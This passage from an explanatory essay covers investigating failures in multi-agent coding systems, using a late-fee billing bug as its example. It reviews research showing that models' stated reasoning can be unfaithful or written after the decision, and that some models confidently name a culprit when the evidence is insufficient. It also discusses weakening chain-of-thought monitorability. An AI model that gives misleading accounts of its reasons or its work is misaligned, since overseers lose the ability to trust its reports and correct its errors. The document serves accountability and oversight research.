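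But the example makes the log look more useful than it would be. A used UTC without noticing that it was making a choice, and an agent won't log a choice it doesn't notice. A company can partly solve this by listing the kinds of choice that always need an entry, such as units, time zones and rounding. Someone still has to think of time zones in advance, and orchestrators have the same difficulty when they write briefs.

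Even perfect records might not identify a single cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes incomplete records from "diffuse causation", where harm results from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. The late fee is an example, so the engineer can only attribute it jointly to A, B and the orchestrator that divided the work.

### Asking the agents

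The orchestrator's explanation of why A used UTC is not evidence of A's actual reason. The orchestrator is still running and will probably give a fluent answer if asked, but its only information about A's work comes from the brief, the report and any files it has opened. These could be the same whether A copied the payment table deliberately or used UTC out of habit. The answer may still be correct, because matching an existing table is a common reason to use UTC.

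Resuming A is better, because A's history contains the files it read and anything it wrote about them. Its explanation is still new text, though. In the notation used earlier for a single step, A made its choice $u_t$ from the goal $g$ and its history up to that point, $h_t$. It writes its explanation $z$ from its whole history $h_T$ and the engineer's question $q$:

$$u_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, h_t) \qquad z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g, h_T, q)$$

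The later text includes the finished code, the passing tests and a question that may mention an angry customer in Auckland. These can shape the explanation but could not have influenced the choice. The choice may also have been partly random. If A would pick UTC in only 60% of identical runs, a complete explanation would have to include chance, which models seldom give as a reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' self-explanations, warns that a model can give a coherent justification even for a wrong answer, and that a single run isn't definitive evidence because outputs vary. An engineer could therefore give A's saved history to several copies of the model, ask each one a neutral question such as "how did you choose the time format?", and compare the answers. If the answers disagree, none of them deserves much trust. Agreement is limited evidence, since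 the copies could all give the same plausible but false explanation.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations to a 1977 finding by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose subjects explained their preferences with plausible reasons that had not determined them. The subjects weren't lying, and a resumed sub-agent could likewise give a false account of its reasons without trying to deceive.

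### Reasons written at the time

Reasoning that A wrote before it acted is better evidence than an explanation it gives a month later, but it can also be wrong. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the model's decision. They commonly test this by planting a hint to the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

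The same review cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. If that holds for coding agents, a transcript should be fairly reliable for a difficult calculation, where the model has to write out intermediate results, and less reliable for a choice like using UTC, which a model can make without writing out any reasoning.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that, on the models and datasets tested, a model's final answer could be read from its internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) before it began to reason. Altering that activity made models change their answers. When models were pushed toward a wrong answer, some wrote false statements to support it, and others reached conclusions that didn't follow from what they had written. This shows that written reasoning can come after the decision it appears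 to produce, but not how often that happens in ordinary coding.

Reasoning can also leave out the part that matters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that wrote an alternative history of a war. The model planned the geopolitics at length in its reasoning, but in 27 of 30 samples it didn't mention how it would portray President Wilson. In the other three, it described him as neutral without mentioning that this contradicted the prompt. The portrayal was an implicit decision, much like A's use of UTC, and a complete transcript wouldn't have explained it.

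The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Engineers also can't easily look up how reliable a particular model's stated reasons are. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish some, measure and report faithfulness differently.

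### Testing a reason by running the work again

An engineer can test A's stated reason without access to the model's internals. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines one such test. The engineer changes one factor in the prompt and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, and the new explanation doesn't mention that factor, the explanation is unfaithful.

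For A, the factor to change is the payment table. The engineer restores the files as they were before A started and runs the same brief 20 times, then converts the table to local time and runs the brief another 20 times.

| Invented results | Runs that chose UTC, original table | Runs that chose UTC, local-time table | Likely explanation |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| Case 1 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | A mostly follows the table |
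| Case 2 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | A uses UTC whatever the table contains |

Rerunning is the only method here that can recover a cause without a written reason. In case 1, the engineer would have good evidence for the cause even if A had never mentioned time zones. In case 2, a sentence in A's transcript about matching the table would explain the choice poorly, even though A wrote it at the time.

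The test can show only what A tends to do, not what happened in the one run that produced the bug. To run it, the engineer needs the original brief, project instructions, files and model version, and the provider may have retired the model by then. The test also covers only the factors that someone thinks to vary. If A copied UTC from a comment in another file, changing the payment table alone wouldn't reveal that.

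### Finding the step that went wrong

The billing engineer knows which line to ask about. But an investigator often knows only that the final result is wrong, and has to find out which of several agents caused the error and at what step.

Zhang and colleagues made this a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The best automated results were poor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives them as 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, and warns that weak attribution can produce the wrong explanation even when the record is complete and precise.

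The Who&When logs, however, recorded what each agent produced but not the prompt and history it was working from. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases even a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such logs. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. It stores the input to every step, the agents' configuration and the design of the system. They then removed parts of the record and measured how well a model could still find the cause.

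| Record given to the investigating model | Right agent | Right step |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's input | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This is the most direct evidence of how a partial record limits an investigator. Without the inputs, the log shows the order of events but not what each agent knew when it acted. That matters a great deal under context isolation, because agents working on the same task have different information. If the log shows only that B printed a local date, an investigator can't tell whether B ignored A's choice or never had access to it.

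Even with a complete record, the model picked the wrong step 70% of the time. The task is hard because each run has about 25 candidate steps on average, according to *ReCast* (2026), which used runs from two of the three systems. In one system, Magentic-One, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early mistakes such as a badly divided task may cause no visible trouble until much later. When the investigator could rerun the system from a suspected step, it found only six more of the 220.

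These scores come from older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and the investigator usually had the correct answer to the original task for comparison. Someone investigating a new kind of failure may not have that answer.

### When experts disagree

The benchmarks assume that each failure has one decisive step. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* by asking three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an agent writes code before searching the web. An expert who thinks the agent should have searched first marks that step as a mistake, while another finds it acceptable.

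Earlier work underestimated models because it marked reasonable answers as wrong, according to In and colleagues. They instead scored each model on how closely its ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' combined ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. On runs averaging 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random guessing. On runs averaging 33 steps, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for guessing.

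They are probably right that some "wrong" answers were defensible. But scores on the longer runs were still well short of perfect under the more forgiving test, so the benchmark's design doesn't explain all of the difficulty. The experts could also mark any number of steps, while Chen and colleagues' annotators had to choose one, so the experts had more room to disagree.

One expert might blame the late fee on the briefs, another on A's line and a third on B's. Chen and colleagues' rule could give a fourth answer. If an orchestrator is responsible for checking the combined work, the decisive step is the one where it fails to catch the error. The engineer can establish the facts from the transcripts, but the choice among these answers depends on what each agent's job was.

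### A visible failure with no visible origin

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a record an investigator needs by planting faults with known origins. In each task, a group of components has to update a specific item, such as a customer's order. At one step, the researchers insert a reference to the wrong item. The reference is valid, so it causes no error at first. Several steps later, another component follows it and updates the wrong item, and a final check reports the mismatch.

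Five models examined 312 runs, 216 of which had a fault. The ranges show the lowest and highest scores among the models.

| Record given to the model | Detecting the failure (F1) | Finding the step where it began |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Complete | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Fields compatible with OpenTelemetry | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Complete, but with all content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
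| Order, type, status and links of events only | 82.7–100% | 0% |

With the limited records, the models detected that something had failed but usually identified the step where the damage appeared as the cause. A company's monitoring could therefore catch every failure without showing where any of them began. Zhu and Pu used a conservative set of general OpenTelemetry fields, which didn't include the faulty choice, but developers can add their own fields.

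Removing only the information about what each component chose also reduced accuracy to zero. Some of this drop was inevitable because the runs came in pairs that differed only in where the fault began, and without the components' choices the two records in a pair were identical. An investigator could only guess between them. The models did worse than guessing because they almost always picked the later step, where the wrong reference took effect.

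The models scored high with complete records, but they did much worse on real failures. Zhu and Pu gave them 218 runs from TraceElephant, with long inputs shortened, and the models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of the runs. With the content blanked out, they never found it. Unlike a planted fault, which has one clear origin, a real run can contain several doubtful steps.

Some models also name a culprit when the evidence can't identify one. Zhu and Pu gave them pairs of identical records with different origins and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. On the more detailed of these records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%.

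Asking the models to rule out other origins before answering brought Opus 5 to zero and GPT-5.5 to 38.9%, but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol more reluctant to answer when the evidence was sufficient. An engineer who has a model investigate the late fee should therefore ask it which other explanations fit the same record.

### What to record, and what it costs

A useful record shows what each agent had in its context when it acted, what it chose, and where that choice came from. It also includes the IDs that connect each action to a brief, and the versions of the model, instructions and files, so that someone can rerun the work.

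A transcript takes up little space if the harness saves each message once. At about four characters per token, the 107,000 tokens of work by A and B take up less than half a megabyte. Saving the complete input to every model call takes much more space, because each call repeats the history so far. If A made 30 calls while its history grew evenly to 62,000 tokens, the inputs would total about 960,000 tokens, over 15 times the length of its transcript. An engineer can instead reconstruct the inputs from the transcript, provided it also records every compaction and any text the harness added.

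Reading the record takes more effort than storing it. Experts in a study by In and colleagues needed an average of 31 minutes for each of the longer runs. That is easy to justify when investigating a single late fee, but impractical for thousands of runs in case one contains a mistake. A decision log makes the search quicker. If A wrote 20 entries of 60 tokens each, the log would be 1,200 tokens long, about 2% of the length of its work.

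Keeping a log may also affect the work. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a model to explain itself can influence its decision and sometimes reduces accuracy. An agent that has to name an alternative to UTC might realize that customers need local time, or it might waste effort defending trivial choices. A team should compare results with and without the log before requiring it everywhere.

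Privacy is harder to deal with, because A's transcript could contain customers' names and payments from the database it read. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that systems for storing traces support redaction, time limits on storage, or summaries of where information came from. But blanking out all the content left Zhu and Pu's models unable to find a fault's origin.

Their results suggest a more selective approach. When they removed tool inputs, tool results and changes of state but left the rest, the models still found the origin in 81% to 100% of cases. With a compact record of who acted, what they chose, where the options came from and the result of the final check, the models found it in 86% to 100%. Qwen 3.7 Max had found it in only 40% of cases with the complete record, so the extra detail apparently made the task harder.

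This seems to conflict with TraceElephant, where removing the inputs did a lot of damage. The results probably differ because Zhu and Pu's records have a separate field for each choice and its source. In an ordinary transcript, that information is scattered through the inputs and disappears with them. Redaction is therefore much safer if the agent has already logged its choices.

The company could then keep the two kinds of record for different lengths of time. If the log's entries refer to tables and not to customers, it contains little personal data and can stay with the code while the code is in use. The company can delete the full transcripts once mistakes have had time to surface, which for this billing service means at least one full payment period plus the time customers take to complain.
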